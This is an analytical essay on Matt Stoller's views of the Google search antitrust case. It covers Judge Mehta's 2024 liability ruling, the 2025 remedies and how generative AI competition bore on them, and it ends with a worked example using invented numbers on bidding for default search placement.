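# Matt Stoller on the Google search monopoly case and generative AI

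## The search case and Stoller's welcome for the 2024 ruling

*United States v. Google* is the antitrust case in which a federal court in Washington held that Google had illegally kept its monopoly on internet search. The US Justice Department and 11 states sued in October 2020, and 38 more states and territories filed a companion suit about two months later. Judge Amit Mehta heard the suits together, in two phases. The liability phase ended on August 5, 2024, when he ruled that Google had broken the law. The remedies phase, on what Google must do about it, ended in September 2025 with an order that let Google keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for placement.

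Matt Stoller welcomed the first result and attacked the second. He writes BIG, a newsletter about monopolies, wrote the book *Goliath: The 100-Year War Between Monopoly Power and Democracy*, and hosts the podcast Organized Money with David Dayen of the magazine The American Prospect. He is also research director of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly nonprofit that, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, gets part of its money from eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Stoller has campaigned on this case as well as commented on it. His organisation recommended a forced sale of assets such as Chrome or the Android operating system before Mehta ruled, and BIG's subscribers helped to pay for Big Tech on Trial, a site that hired a reporter to cover the hearings.

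### Defaults, queries and scale

It is legal for a company to have a monopoly in the United States. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust statute, forbids companies to gain or keep one by unlawfully shutting out rivals, which courts distinguish from growth through a better product, good management or luck. The complaint accused Google of unlawfully keeping its monopoly, an offence lawyers call monopoly maintenance.

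The disputed contracts made Google the default search engine, the one a phone or browser uses unless its owner changes the setting. Google paid Apple, Samsung, Mozilla, the wireless carriers and others for this position, mostly with a share of the advertising revenue from the resulting searches. The court put the payment to Apple at about $20 billion in 2022. Apple and Mozilla, in return for the money, made Google the default in their Safari and Firefox browsers. On Android phones, whose operating system Google owns, Google combined two contracts. One required phone makers that wanted Google's app store to preload Google's search too. The other gave makers and carriers a share of revenue on terms that made the exclusivity explicit.

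That is a lot of money for a setting that anyone can change. In *Emergency Pod*, a September 2025 episode of Organized Money, Dayen says he has switched his own phone and browser to DuckDuckGo, a small rival. But he adds that most people never do this, and the trial evidence showed that Google knew it.

Being the default also gives a search engine data on what users click. When someone types a query, the engine returns a page of links and records which ones the person clicks. Over many queries, those clicks show which results were useful, and the engine reorders its results accordingly. Better results keep users, more users bring more clicks and more advertising, and the advertising pays for the next round of default contracts. A rival without defaults gets few queries, so it has little data to improve its results and stays worse. It may then fail to win users even when they have a free choice,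 because its product is by then inferior. Mehta called the volume of queries and click data "scale" and described it as the "essential raw material" of a search engine.

This account predicts that Google will have the best search engine. Much of the disagreement between Stoller and the ruling's critics is about how to interpret that.

### What Mehta decided, and what he said about AI

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's 286-page *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) calls Google "a monopolist" that "has acted as one to maintain its monopoly". Mehta found that by 2020 Google handled nearly 90 percent of US search queries, and almost 95 percent of those on mobile devices. He found that Google had monopoly power in general search and in the text advertisements that accompany search results, but not in search advertising as a whole.

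Exclusive contracts are not unlawful in themselves, so Mehta had to assess the effects of Google's. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the ruling on remedies, summarises his conclusions. The contracts closed off a substantial portion of the search market, denied rivals the scale to compete, and gave other companies less reason to invest in search. They also allowed Google to raise the price of text ads and let their quality slip without meaningful pressure from competitors. Mehta rejected Google's arguments that the contracts improved the product and encouraged competition in neighbouring markets such as phones.

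The plaintiffs did not win everything. Before trial, Mehta had dismissed the states' claim that Google harmed competition by how it treated specialist search sites for travel, restaurants and shopping. After trial, he rejected another claim, about a Google tool for managing advertising campaigns across several search engines. He made no finding on whether Google meant to harm competition, since Section 2 does not require one. A Justice Department lawyer had told him at the opening of the trial that Google "destroyed documents for years", but he declined to punish the company for failing to preserve evidence, a decision Stoller still held against him a year later.

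The ruling was still significant. Meyer (2024) remarked in Fortune that it matters for a judge to call a company with 90 percent of searches a monopolist and to hold that the payments behind that position were illegal, even if most people may find the monopoly obvious.

Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, played only a small part in the 2024 ruling. *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (Lima-Strong, 2025) calls it a "blip" there, in contrast with its prominence a year later. Mehta found that generative AI had not replaced search or removed the need for user data to produce good results, so the data loop still held. No witness at the liability trial described it as a near-term threat to search engines.

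On the trial's opening day, Fortune (2023) carried a statement in which Stoller said that the main use of AI was "combing the internet for answers", so Google would control the future of AI if it kept its search monopoly. His employer, the American Economic Liberties Project, made a similar argument after the ruling, writing in its *Morgan's Monopoly Digest* (2024) that the remedies could determine AI's future.

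These are big claims, and each gets only one sentence. The best support for them is a technique called grounding, which lets an AI model use a search engine so that its answers are current and more accurate. Without grounding, a model whose training stopped in December 2024 has no information about January 2025, and it is more likely to make things up. On the podcast, Stoller drew the natural inference that chatbots make Google's search engine more important, because a company that builds a chatbot now needs access to good search too.

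Stoller credited the point about grounding to the 2024 ruling, but the court set out its findings on grounding at length only in its 2025 opinion. Mehta had pressed the government on the issue at the remedies hearing before that opinion. He suggested that AI companies might not want to compete as search engines and might simply want "better grounding in search", according to *US v. Google*, The Verge's running coverage of the case. The government disagreed and said that the AI companies plainly aimed to compete in the same areas. In August 2024, Stoller could take from the ruling only that AI had not yet weakened Google's hold on search, and it was still his own prediction that search would give Google a hold on AI.

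### Why Stoller thought Google had lost

In *BOOM*, published the day after the ruling, Stoller (August 2024) called the decision "huge" for Google, for the web and for "the revival of monopolization law against giants across the economy". The ruling came fifteen years after officials first investigated the company. He also claimed some credit for BIG's readers, who had written to policymakers, filed comments and paid for a reporter. He said the reporting helped stop the judge from keeping key evidence secret.

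Stoller explained the result the same day in an interview, Democracy Now!'s *Google Is a Monopoly*. He conceded that everybody uses Google's search engine and that it is the best one, but said, "The question is why." His answer was the data loop, which he explained by comparing search to a supermarket. He said Google had bought up all the shelf space on which a search engine could reach the public, so nobody else could get enough users to become good enough to compete. He attributed Google's quality to "their scheme to monopolize".

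That goes further than Mehta did. The judge wrote that Google had not come to dominate search "by happenstance", and he credited its engineers, steady innovation and shrewd business decisions with producing the best search engine in the industry. He held that Google had unlawfully *kept* a monopoly, but not that its contracts were the reason it had the better product in the first place.

Simpson Thacher's *D.C. District Court Rules Against Google in Search Antitrust Case* (2024), a law firm's memorandum, records the response of Kent Walker, a senior Google executive. He said the court had recognised that Google offers the best search engine, but had concluded that Google should not be free to make it easily available. Google had taken the same position before the trial, when it wrote that people use Google "because it's helpful". The company said it would appeal.

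*Some Thoughts on the Google Decision* (Gilman, 2024) develops the argument from quality more fully. Daniel Gilman, of the International Center for Law & Economics, thought the opinion careful and in many respects defensible, but wrong about causation. He argues that Google became the leading search engine before it made the default agreements, and that people switch away from defaults when they want to. Windows computers come with Microsoft's browser and its search engine, Bing, already in place, yet Google leads Bing comfortably on American desktops. In Europe, where Android phones must show their owners a menu of search engines, Google's share of mobile search is about 96 percent.

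Gilman also objects to the standard of proof. Mehta did not require the plaintiffs to show that the market would have been competitive without the contracts. He relied on the 2001 appeal ruling against Microsoft, which had accepted weaker proof. In Gilman's view, the lower standard was a special allowance for rivals in their infancy, such as the Netscape browser, and Bing, with reported advertising revenue of more than $20 billion a year, is too established to qualify. On how strongly defaults influence people, Mehta gave weight to the Justice Department's expert witness, Antonio Rangel, who had pointed to national differences in organ donation. Gilman found that Rangel's own experiments concerned things like pictures of cereal boxes, which participants in one experiment saw for half a second at most. It is hard to estimate from such experiments what percentage of iPhone owners would keep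 a default search engine.

The figures from Windows and Europe show that a default does not lock users in, but they do less damage to the argument about the data loop. Europeans who pick Google from a menu are choosing among search engines that have had very unequal access to data for many years, so their choice doesn't show how good the others would be with more data. The chronology is a bigger problem for Stoller. If Google was ahead before the contracts mattered, the contracts may explain why nobody caught up, but not why Google was in front. Mehta needed only the first explanation to find monopoly maintenance, while Stoller claimed something close to both in the interview.

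He was also imprecise about advertising. He said Google is worth $2 trillion because it "effectively can tax every company in the economy for marketing". Mehta did find that Google could raise the price of text advertisements with little to restrain it, but he found no monopoly power in search advertising as a whole, let alone in marketing.

Stoller also predicted that Apple would probably build its own search engine, because it would now have to plan for losing the $20 billion to $30 billion a year that, by his figures, Google was paying it. He expected investors to put money into search again. He also expected the heads of large companies in other industries to receive a memo asking whether they were doing anything similar, and to pull back for fear of a lawsuit. The Apple prediction depended on the payments ending, but Mehta later allowed them to continue.

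Stoller feared that whoever won the 2024 election might "settle this case on the cheap". Donald Trump's first administration had brought the case, but Stoller thought that Trump had since turned away from economic populism, and that Kamala Harris was too close to Silicon Valley donors. The case went to a contested hearing instead of being settled, and it was the judge's decision that later disappointed him.

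### The choice in October 2024

Mehta opened the remedies phase in September 2024 by ordering the plaintiffs to file a high-level outline of what they might ask for. They filed it on October 8. Stoller wrote about it that month in a BIG post, *The Rage of Google*, where he said a court could either ban the tactics Google had used or remove the power it had gained from them.

The data loop shows why these are different. If every exclusive contract disappeared tomorrow, Google would still have the click data from more than a decade of defaults, the better results that data produced, and the income to outbid anyone for the next contract. A rival could make Apple an offer, but it would have a worse search engine and less money. Antitrust lawyers call such advantages the fruits of the violation. A ban on exclusive contracts is a conduct remedy, which governs a company's behaviour without breaking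 it up, and on its own it would leave Google with these advantages. To address them, a court would have to order something more, such as data sharing or a structural remedy, which is the sale of part of the company. The proposal Google filed that December was a conduct remedy.

The Justice Department sorted its ideas into four groups. The first covered distribution: the default contracts, the payments, and Google's use of Chrome, Android and its app store to favour its own search. Another covered the data Google had accumulated and ways of giving rivals access to it. A third covered how Google produces and displays search results, and the last covered its advertising business. The department had not yet committed to any of these options, which included structural remedies. It made its first full proposal for a judgment, including the sale of Chrome, on November 20.

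The October outline already covered AI, although the liability trial had barely dealt with it. The department wanted to prevent Google from using its browser, operating system and app store to favor new ways into search, including AI features. It also considered letting websites stay in Google's search results while refusing to let Google use their pages for AI. A publisher that blocks Google's search crawler altogether disappears from the search engine most Americans use, so it has little bargaining power. Both measures addressed the concern Stoller had raised in 2023, that power over search would carry over into AI.

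Google drew the opposite conclusion from AI. In a 2024 blog post that Lima-Strong quotes, the company described a "highly dynamic" market that AI had rapidly reshaped since the trial, with new entrants and new ways of finding information. The trial had ended in November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and its record could not settle which view was right.

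## Whether the 2025 remedies met the legal standard

The remedies hearing ran from April 22 to May 9, 2025, and nearly 50 witnesses gave evidence. The two sides disagreed about almost everything, including which remedies Mehta had the power to order. Google thought he could do little more than ban the kind of contract he had found unlawful. The plaintiffs wanted a set of measures that would work together to restore competition. Mehta ruled on September 2, 2025, and entered the final judgment on December 5.

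### What each side asked for and what Mehta ordered

The US District Court for the District of Columbia set out the requested remedies and its decisions on them in its September opinion. The requests included syndication, in which Google supplies its search results and text ads for a rival to show on its own site, and a choice screen, a menu from which users pick their search engine.

| Subject | Plaintiffs' request | Google's proposal | Mehta's order |
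|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Immediate sale | No sale | No sale |
| Android | Sale if competition had not grown substantially after five years, unless Google could show that Android was not a significant cause | No sale | No sale |
| Exclusive contracts | Ban | Ban, including for the Gemini app and Google Assistant | Ban for Search, Chrome, Assistant and the Gemini app |
| Default payments | Ban on nearly all | Payments continue | Payments continue, but Google can tie them to placement for only a year at a time |
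| Data sharing | Search index, user and advertising data | None | Some index and user data, no advertising data |
| Syndication | Search results and text ads | None | Both, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Choice screens | Required on Google products | None | None |
| Self-preferencing | Ban | No ban | No ban |
| Oversight | Technical committee and compliance officer | Compliance officer | Technical committee |
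| Duration | Up to 10 years | 3 years | 6 years |

Stoller said on Organized Money that Mehta had basically accepted Google's remedy. That is a fair description of the terms on contracts and payments. In *The Google decision isn't popular but it's the right one*, Ingram defends the ruling against Stoller and other critics, but he agrees with the analyst Ben Thompson that Google had already proposed most of the contract terms and adopted some of them.

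This criticism is unfair to the rest of the order. In *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), Mehta wrote that removing the exclusive terms "will not unleash competition", because Google would keep the fruits of the violation. The order's data sharing and syndication, neither of which Google had offered, were meant to let rivals provide good results while they built their own technology. But Ingram notes that competitors get only one snapshot of the index data and two of the click data, where some had hoped for a continuous feed.

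The sides then failed to agree on the text of the judgment, so Mehta settled the details himself. The plaintiffs wanted "GenAI product" to mean anything that uses generative AI, which would have covered features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google wanted a short list of narrow categories. In its December opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia chose a middle definition, which covers a product if one of its main functions is to answer questions on a wide variety of topics.

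Mehta also decided who may receive Google's data. A "qualified competitor" must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete. It must prove this again every year, a condition the plaintiffs called red tape. Mehta sided with Google on the annual requirement because a company could otherwise qualify, collect the data and give up competing. He deferred to the plaintiffs where he was still in doubt after weighing the evidence. Courthouse News reported that he had largely sided with the government on the need for data sharing and syndication.

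### The four aims of a remedy

Stoller responded in BIG within a day of the September ruling. Pluralistic (2025), the writer Cory Doctorow's blog, quotes his charge of "lawlessness, incoherence and deference to big business". On the podcast, Stoller argued that Supreme Court precedent requires a judge who finds an illegal monopoly to end it, prevent it from recurring, confiscate its fruits, and deter the company from trying again. He said Mehta had ignored the duty to end the monopoly.

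The courts' list is slightly different. In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery* (1968), the Supreme Court called for relief that would "terminate the illegal monopoly", deny the defendant the fruits of its violation, and leave no practices likely to result in monopolization. The D.C. Circuit, which hears appeals from Mehta's court, repeated these aims in its 2001 Microsoft decision and added another from a 1972 case, to "unfetter a market from anticompetitive conduct".

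Stoller is right about termination, but he lists deterrence where the courts list freeing the market. The Supreme Court has also said that judges should not use antitrust remedies to punish past wrongs. The best support for deterrence in Mehta's opinion is a line he quotes from Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp's antitrust treatise, a work Stoller strongly dislikes.

Mehta quoted three of the four aims in his main text and dealt with the fourth, terminating the monopoly, in a footnote. He noted that the judge who reconsidered the Microsoft remedy in 2002 had thought termination an improper aim in that case. He said he did not need to decide the issue because he had independent reasons for refusing a break-up and the plaintiffs were not relying on termination to justify their remedies. Dayen read part of the footnote aloud on the podcast and mocked it as a refusal without reasons, though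 Mehta gives the reasons some fifty pages later.

Stoller's reading has support from a less hostile critic. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on U.S. v. Google Remedies* (2025), John Newman, a law professor and former deputy director of the Federal Trade Commission's competition bureau, said that Mehta had openly declined to do all that the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit had told him to do, and that this was hard to describe as judicial humility.

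Other Supreme Court language helps Stoller. *Judicial Remedies To Restore Competition in the Market for General Search* quotes the Court's statement that adequate relief should "break up or render impotent the monopoly power". On that view, the judge has to deal with the monopoly power as well as the behaviour that protected it. But a judge could make that power harmless without breaking up the company, and the D.C. Circuit wrote only that a remedy "must seek" the four aims.

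In *United Shoe*, the government had gone back to court because it believed ten years of restrictions on the company's conduct had not restored competition. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could order further measures. The case is therefore better authority for toughening a remedy that has failed than for ordering a sale at the start.

Stoller bases his point about deterrence on a comparison with Microsoft. *Remediating monopoly* (2025), a net.wars column by the journalist Wendy Grossman, reports his argument that Mehta's remedies will "obviously" fail, above all at humbling Google's leaders. Microsoft also avoided a break-up, but its leaders came out of the case wary of further trouble with regulators.

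The comparison does little to support selling Chrome. If Microsoft's leaders learned caution while keeping the whole company, deterrence does not require a sale. Stoller could reply that a trial judge had ordered Microsoft split in two before the D.C. Circuit overturned the order, and that Google never had such a scare. He noted on the podcast that Google's share price jumped after Mehta's ruling, which suggests that investors, at least, did not think the company had been humbled.

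### The dispute over causation

Stoller traces the refusal to break up Google to Hovenkamp, whom he considers an establishment figure and a successor to Robert Bork, a scholar who did much to narrow antitrust law. In Stoller's account, judges before Hovenkamp had to identify and dismantle the sources of an illegal monopolist's power, however the company had gained it. Hovenkamp then wrote that a judge could block only the particular means the company had used, and the D.C. Circuit adopted his rule in 2001 without any basis in Supreme Court precedent. Mehta, who cited Hovenkamp 23 times by Stoller's count, followed it.

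Stoller's history is partly right, but he misdescribes the rule. Under the sentence that the D.C. Circuit took from the treatise, structural remedies require "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the unlawful conduct and the monopoly power. The rule does not confine a judge to banning the conduct.

That was closer to Google's position that any remedy beyond a ban on the contracts required proof of but-for causation, meaning that Google would have lost its monopoly without them. Mehta said this reading stretched the Microsoft decision "beyond recognition". The plaintiffs in Microsoft had not proved but-for causation either, yet the D.C. Circuit sent the break-up back for reconsideration instead of ruling it out. No one can reconstruct how search would have developed over a decade without Google's contracts, and even Google's economic expert said he could not describe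 that world precisely.

Mehta cited Hovenkamp's treatise against Google for the view that a monopolist should bear the risk of uncertainty its own acts created, and that judges should resolve reasonable doubts about the remedy against the monopolist. So the number of citations to the treatise doesn't tell us much about which side it helped.

Instead of Google's test, Mehta used a sliding scale that requires a stronger causal connection for a more drastic remedy. The judge in the 2002 Microsoft decision had used the same approach, and the full D.C. Circuit affirmed her order in 2004, so Newman was wrong to call it a bizarre new method with no precedent. He makes a better practical objection, that the strength of evidence and the severity of a remedy have no common unit, so two judges could look at the same record and disagree about whether it justifies a sale.

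Mehta thought the evidence tying Google's dominance to its illegal conduct was strong, but not strong enough to justify divestiture. Half of US queries went through the defaults that Google's contracts covered. Microsoft would have needed 17.5 years to collect the click and query data that Google gets in 13 months. Google's market share had also grown by nine percentage points between 2009 and 2020. But he also weighed the lawful strengths he had credited in 2024, Google's brand, and Microsoft's failure to take mobile phones seriously in time. After two trials, he could not find that Google's dominance was "sufficiently attributable to its illegal conduct to justify divestiture".

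Mehta had further objections to selling Chrome. The browser accounts for about 20 percent of US searches, but the plaintiffs had never alleged that Google broke the law by making its own search engine the default there. Chrome relies on Google for sign-in, data storage, security and updates, and he expected a sale to make the browser worse. The plaintiffs had also not shown that the other remedies would fail without the sale, and they had not explained how selling Android would promote competition in search.

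This reasoning is weakest in how it treats quality. Mehta counted Google's better search engine among the lawful causes of its dominance, but he admitted that "in some sense" even its quality could be traced to the exclusive contracts. If the data loop worked as he had found, treating all of that quality as lawful success credits Google with part of what it gained unlawfully. The Supreme Court has said that doubts about a remedy should be resolved in the government's favour, and there was plenty of doubt here. The higher test for structural remedies instead requires the plaintiffs to remove that doubt.

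Mehta could not drop that test because he sits in Washington and has to follow the D.C. Circuit. The plaintiffs themselves had agreed that the higher test applied to structural remedies. Stoller objected that the test comes from a single appeals court and that the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, gives judges wide discretion. Newman thought the passage in the Microsoft decision could be read as advice for that case rather than binding law, but he had sympathy for a judge who followed it. He called the D.C. Circuit the worst in the country on structural remedies and said he would not have sued there if he had wanted a break-up.

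Douglas Melamed, who helped run the Justice Department's antitrust division during the Microsoft case, defends the result in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025). He applies the D.C. Circuit's standard from the Microsoft case, that a remedy should "fit the wrong creating the occasion for the remedy". The wrong in the search case was a set of contracts, so he thinks Mehta was correct not to order a break-up.

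Melamed made one exception, though, for the scope of the ban on Google's illegal conduct, and he found the order's treatment of the default agreements inconsistent. Newman made the same complaint more strongly. He counted six kinds of unlawful conduct in the 2024 ruling and thought the remedy prohibited only three. The Sling's *A Judge Just Decided to Let Google Keep Breaking the Law* also called it a legal error to let most of the harmful conduct continue, since a remedy must leave no practices likely to lead to monopolization.

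This is a better argument against the ruling than the one Stoller put first, because it does not depend on a duty to end the monopoly or on any view about Hovenkamp. Even on a narrow view of remedies, a judge is supposed to stop the illegal conduct, and Google can still pay Apple for the default. Mehta allowed the payments mainly because a ban could harm phone makers and browser developers.

### Whom Stoller blamed

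Stoller blamed Mehta first, because he thought Mehta was far too cautious about Google yet reckless about the law. He also suggested that Mehta might be one of the worst judges hearing such cases, and not typical of the rest. He named Leonie Brinkema as one of the better judges. She was about to consider remedies in the government's other monopoly case against Google, over advertising technology.

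A break-up should have been easier to win from Brinkema. Her court is in Virginia, so the D.C. Circuit's decisions do not bind her. Newman pointed out that the case involved an obvious acquisition, which gave her a clear place to split the business. The US Department of Justice also cited the duty in *United Shoe* to "terminate" an illegal monopoly, an argument it had left out of the search case. In a November 2025 brief, it argued that only a structural remedy would do this.

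Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026) reported that Brinkema still declined to order a sale of Google's ad exchange on September 2, 2026, exactly a year after Mehta's ruling. She relied instead on changes in Google's conduct. Gizmodo's *Google manages to weasel its way out* quotes Haworth, a campaigner at the Tech Oversight Project, as saying, "Brinkema and Mehta prove that the courts alone will not save us".

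It is hard to maintain that Mehta was an outlier when a judge whom Stoller had held up as better refused a sale on more favourable facts and law. Dayen's explanation fits the two rulings better. He said on the podcast that many judges fear disruption and look for the least disruptive ruling they can make. That is a guess about motives, but if it is right, we would expect a different judge to rule in much the same way.

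Stoller also blamed the Justice Department. He said that under President Biden, capable political appointees had pushed the department's timid career lawyers to do good work. In his view, Gail Slater, who took over the antitrust division under Trump, had provided no real management, and the division was losing staff. Stoller, who attended the hearing, said that when Mehta asked about ending the monopoly, the government's lawyers replied that they were not asking for that.

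Mehta's footnote confirms the last point, citing the closing arguments. Stoller said that the link to Slater's management was only his guess and that she had not tried to weaken the case. His employer, the American Economic Liberties Project, was less critical of the lawyers. In its *DOJ & States Must Appeal Judge Mehta’s Act of Judicial Cowardice*, a spokeswoman, Hegde, said the department and the states had "presented a compelling set of remedies".

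The ad tech case suggests that the omission was not why the government failed to win a forced sale of Chrome, since the Justice Department invoked termination there and still lost. But the omission let Mehta avoid a question he would otherwise have had to answer, and it may hurt the government on appeal, because appeals courts are reluctant to consider arguments that a party gave up at trial.

### The appeals

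Google has appealed to the D.C. Circuit to challenge the 2024 finding that it broke the law, and the government has cross-appealed over the default payments. The parties have asked the court to schedule oral argument for as early as December 9, 2026.

The day after the ruling, Stoller had predicted Google's appeal. Dayen wondered whether the company would bother, having won almost every point on remedies. Stoller said it would face private lawsuits indefinitely unless it got rid of the finding that it was an illegal monopolist. He also said the government needed to appeal, though he expected its briefs to be poor. Dayen considered an appeal by the states much more likely than one by the Justice Department. He thought the latter somewhat unlikely because he found Slater's statement on the ruling noncommittal and Trump was lobbying the European Union on Google's behalf, but the department did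 appeal.

Newman would have appealed too, but he did not think the government's chances were good. Appeals judges seldom order tougher remedies than the trial judge did, and rulings that give something to each side tend to survive. By challenging the payments, the government at least avoids the higher causation test for structural remedies. A three-judge panel could not overturn that test, because the full D.C. Circuit adopted it. The government still has to overcome Mehta's findings about the harm a payment ban would do, and appeals courts usually defer to trial judges on facts.

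Google's appeal puts more at risk for Stoller's side. If the D.C. Circuit reverses the finding of liability, there will be no violation to remedy, and Google will no longer have to share data or avoid exclusive contracts.

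## Whether competition from generative AI justified lighter remedies

The proposed ban on default payments most directly targeted the conduct Mehta had condemned in 2024. He agreed that a ban could open the search market to competition, but he refused to impose one because he feared it would hurt the companies Google pays and their customers. He also thought a ban was less necessary after the arrival of generative AI, which he said had "changed the course of this case". Stoller objected to both reasons.

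### The harm a payment ban might do

Google paid its distributors more than $26 billion in 2021, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia. If Google had to stop paying, phone makers and browser developers would look for another search engine that would pay them, and Apple would have more reason to build its own. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified that he couldn't disagree that Google's payments had discouraged Apple from building one. The plaintiffs' economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that 31 percent of queries might move to Google's competitors, but Judge Mehta found that figure too speculative.

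Mehta thought a ban would leave the distributors with two bad options. They could keep Google as the default and earn nothing, while Google saved tens of billions of dollars on Apple alone and could spend the money on further improving its search engine. Or the distributors could switch to a worse search engine for less money. Rivals would pay less if they no longer had to bid against Google, and many users would go back to Google, taking their advertising revenue with them.

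Witnesses from these companies described what they might do without the money. Mozilla feared a downward spiral that could put Firefox out of business. Samsung said it might raise prices or remove features from its phones, and Cue said Apple would do less. Mehta also relied on an economic study that modelled Bing as the default on desktop browsers. Google's market share fell significantly in the model, but consumers were much worse off because many people who preferred Google never switched back. Mehta admitted he could not predict these harms with any certainty, but he thought the risk was large enough to refuse the ban.

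On Organized Money, Stoller ridiculed the idea of protecting Apple's budget for developing phones. He said Mehta had found an illegal monopoly in search and was now weighing it against possible effects on phones, a product the case had not examined.

That claim is too strong. Mehta heard evidence about phones at the remedies hearing, and he cited earlier decisions under which judges should weigh the hardship a remedy may cause. But the evidence was thin. Most of it came from executives whose companies receive the payments, and Mehta cited no estimate of how much of Google's money reaches phone buyers through lower prices.

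In Techdirt's *Judge Mehta's Google Antitrust Remedies*, Mike Masnick defends the decision. He had expected any remedy to be useless or harmful to the competitors it was supposed to help. He thinks banning Google's payments would probably kill Firefox and weaken Samsung against Apple, while saving Google billions and leaving it with most of its users. He concludes that the payments are essential to greater competition.

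However, Masnick describes competition between browsers and between phones. Firefox competes with Chrome but sends its users' searches to Google by default, so funding it with Google's money does little to help rival search engines. His argument is also much stronger for Mozilla than for Apple, which can survive without Google's $20 billion a year.

An exception for small browser developers would have dealt with much of the problem, but the plaintiffs did not propose one. The only exception they proposed was a temporary one for Android partners that showed users a choice screen. In a footnote, Mehta mentioned another compromise, under which Google could pay for distribution but not for the default position. He said he had too little evidence to consider it, partly because the plaintiffs had not proposed it either. The government is therefore partly responsible for the all-or-nothing choice.

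### The forecast about AI

Even if a ban was too risky, Mehta had to explain how competition could recover while the payments continued. He conceded that distributors would "stick with Google because it can pay more", and that this would leave in place the forces that had frozen the market. Dayen read the passage aloud on the podcast and called it the craziest part of the ruling. He thought the judge was admitting that his remedy would let Google keep entrenching its monopoly.

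AI was Mehta's main answer to this problem. At the first trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described internet search as Silicon Valley's "biggest no fly zone" for investors. By the remedies hearing, investors and large technology companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that could take over some of a search engine's work. OpenAI had just announced raising $40 billion. Perplexity, a start-up that answers questions using web searches, had risen in value from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2024. New companies such as xAI and DeepSeek had caught up with the leading models within months, and no company stayed ahead for long.

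Mehta also found that AI had so far done little damage to Google's search engine. Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, had increased its US searches by 1.5 to 2 percent. People also seldom used chatbots for shopping queries, which bring in the most advertising revenue. Mehta and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, both expected that to change, and Pichai pointed out that ChatGPT had already launched a shopping feature.

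Mehta concluded from this that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He therefore hoped that Google would not "simply outbid competitors for distribution" once someone had a better product. He was also reluctant to put Google at a disadvantage in a competitive new business. He acknowledged his uncertainty, writing that gazing into a crystal ball was "not exactly a judge's forte".

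Stoller called this reasoning completely incoherent, arguing that Mehta treated AI as a major change only when that helped Google. In 2024 Mehta found that AI had not weakened Google's hold on search. In 2025 he found the same, and even that AI had strengthened Google's position, yet he allowed the payments because AI companies had raised so much money that they might outbid Google.

But Mehta's findings are consistent with each other. A technology can have little effect on a market now and a large effect in five years, and there were good reasons in 2025 to expect this of AI. By Google's estimate, ChatGPT was already handling 1.2 billion queries a day that March. The disagreement is about how much a judge should rely on a forecast after finding that a company broke the law.

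Stoller's side has a better argument on that question than the one he made. Mehta was much stricter with the plaintiffs' forecasts than with his own. He gave little weight to Chipty's testimony that a payment ban would benefit consumers in the long run, partly because she could not say how long it would take, but he did not say when AI companies would start to win defaults. He also gave Google the benefit of the doubt in his forecast about AI, although he had accepted that doubts about a remedy should count against the monopolist.

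Mehta could reply that a ban would have put Mozilla, Samsung and phone buyers at risk, though none of them had broken the law. That is a fair point about the harms of a ban, but it doesn't support the forecast that AI companies will compete for defaults. If they don't, Google gains and everyone else is worse off. Mehta also quoted the Supreme Court's advice that markets are often better than judges at improving consumer welfare. That advice is odd to follow here, because he had found that this market had been frozen for more than ten years.

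The evidence supports Stoller's point that grounding makes Google's search engine more valuable. OpenAI asked Google for a grounding partnership, and Google declined. In The American Prospect, Dayen criticized Mehta for expecting AI to solve the problem of Google's monopoly while conceding that the data Google gained from the monopoly helps it in AI.

Mehta noticed this problem. He wrote that allowing payments made data sharing more necessary, because rivals would still have to compete with Google on price and could only get ahead by offering something better. He planned for competitors to use Google's data to build superior products and win distribution with them. The plan is coherent, but it depends on the data being good enough and on a superior product being able to win default placement.

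Ingram answers Stoller by name and thinks Mehta was mostly right. He thinks AI is taking business from search regardless of what Google wants, and that Google added AI answers to its results because users would otherwise have gone to ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity for them. He compares the case to the one against Microsoft and thinks technology had overtaken both monopolies by the time the courts were finished.

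Ingram admits that nobody knew whether the money going into AI would produce anything of value. He also acknowledges another explanation of what happened to Microsoft, that fear of the Justice Department made the company less aggressive. If so, the history supports strong enforcement and gives little reason to wait for new technology. His argument is more convincing about how people look for information than about defaults. Even if chatbots take many questions away from search engines, Google can use its search income to buy the default positions through which people will reach chatbots.

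### Bidding for a default

An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to outbid Google. Suppose people make a billion searches a year on one company's phones. Of these, 400 million come from people who will use Google whatever the phone maker does. The other 600 million go to whichever search engine is the default. Google earns $50 in advertising for every thousand searches. A new AI company earns $20, because it has fewer advertisers and less data for matching ads to users.

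| Invented figures | Google | New AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Searches gained from the default | 600 million | 600 million |
| Revenue per thousand searches | $50 | $20 |
| Most it can pay without losing money | $30 million | $12 million |

Google can win the default by offering slightly more than $12 million and still keep almost $18 million of the revenue. It does not need an exclusive contract to do this. Under Mehta's order, the phone maker can also install the AI company's app and can choose the default again after a year. But it will face the same two offers then unless the AI company has found a way to earn more.

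Better answers would attract users, and a phone maker might accept less money to please its customers. Cue testified that Apple has to choose what is best for its customers, which he said was still Google. But better answers might not be enough, because a company that earns less than half as much per search can offer a phone maker less than half as much.

Investors could make up the difference. The AI company would need $18 million a year from them to beat Google's highest possible offer of $30 million, and they would provide it only if they expected the default to pay off later. Suppose that after three years the company has enough data and advertisers to earn $60 per thousand searches. The default would then be worth $36 million a year to it, $6 million more than to Google, and the company would need another nine years to recover the $54 million it lost in the first three. If Google's revenue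 had also risen to $60 per thousand searches by then, the investors would never get their money back.

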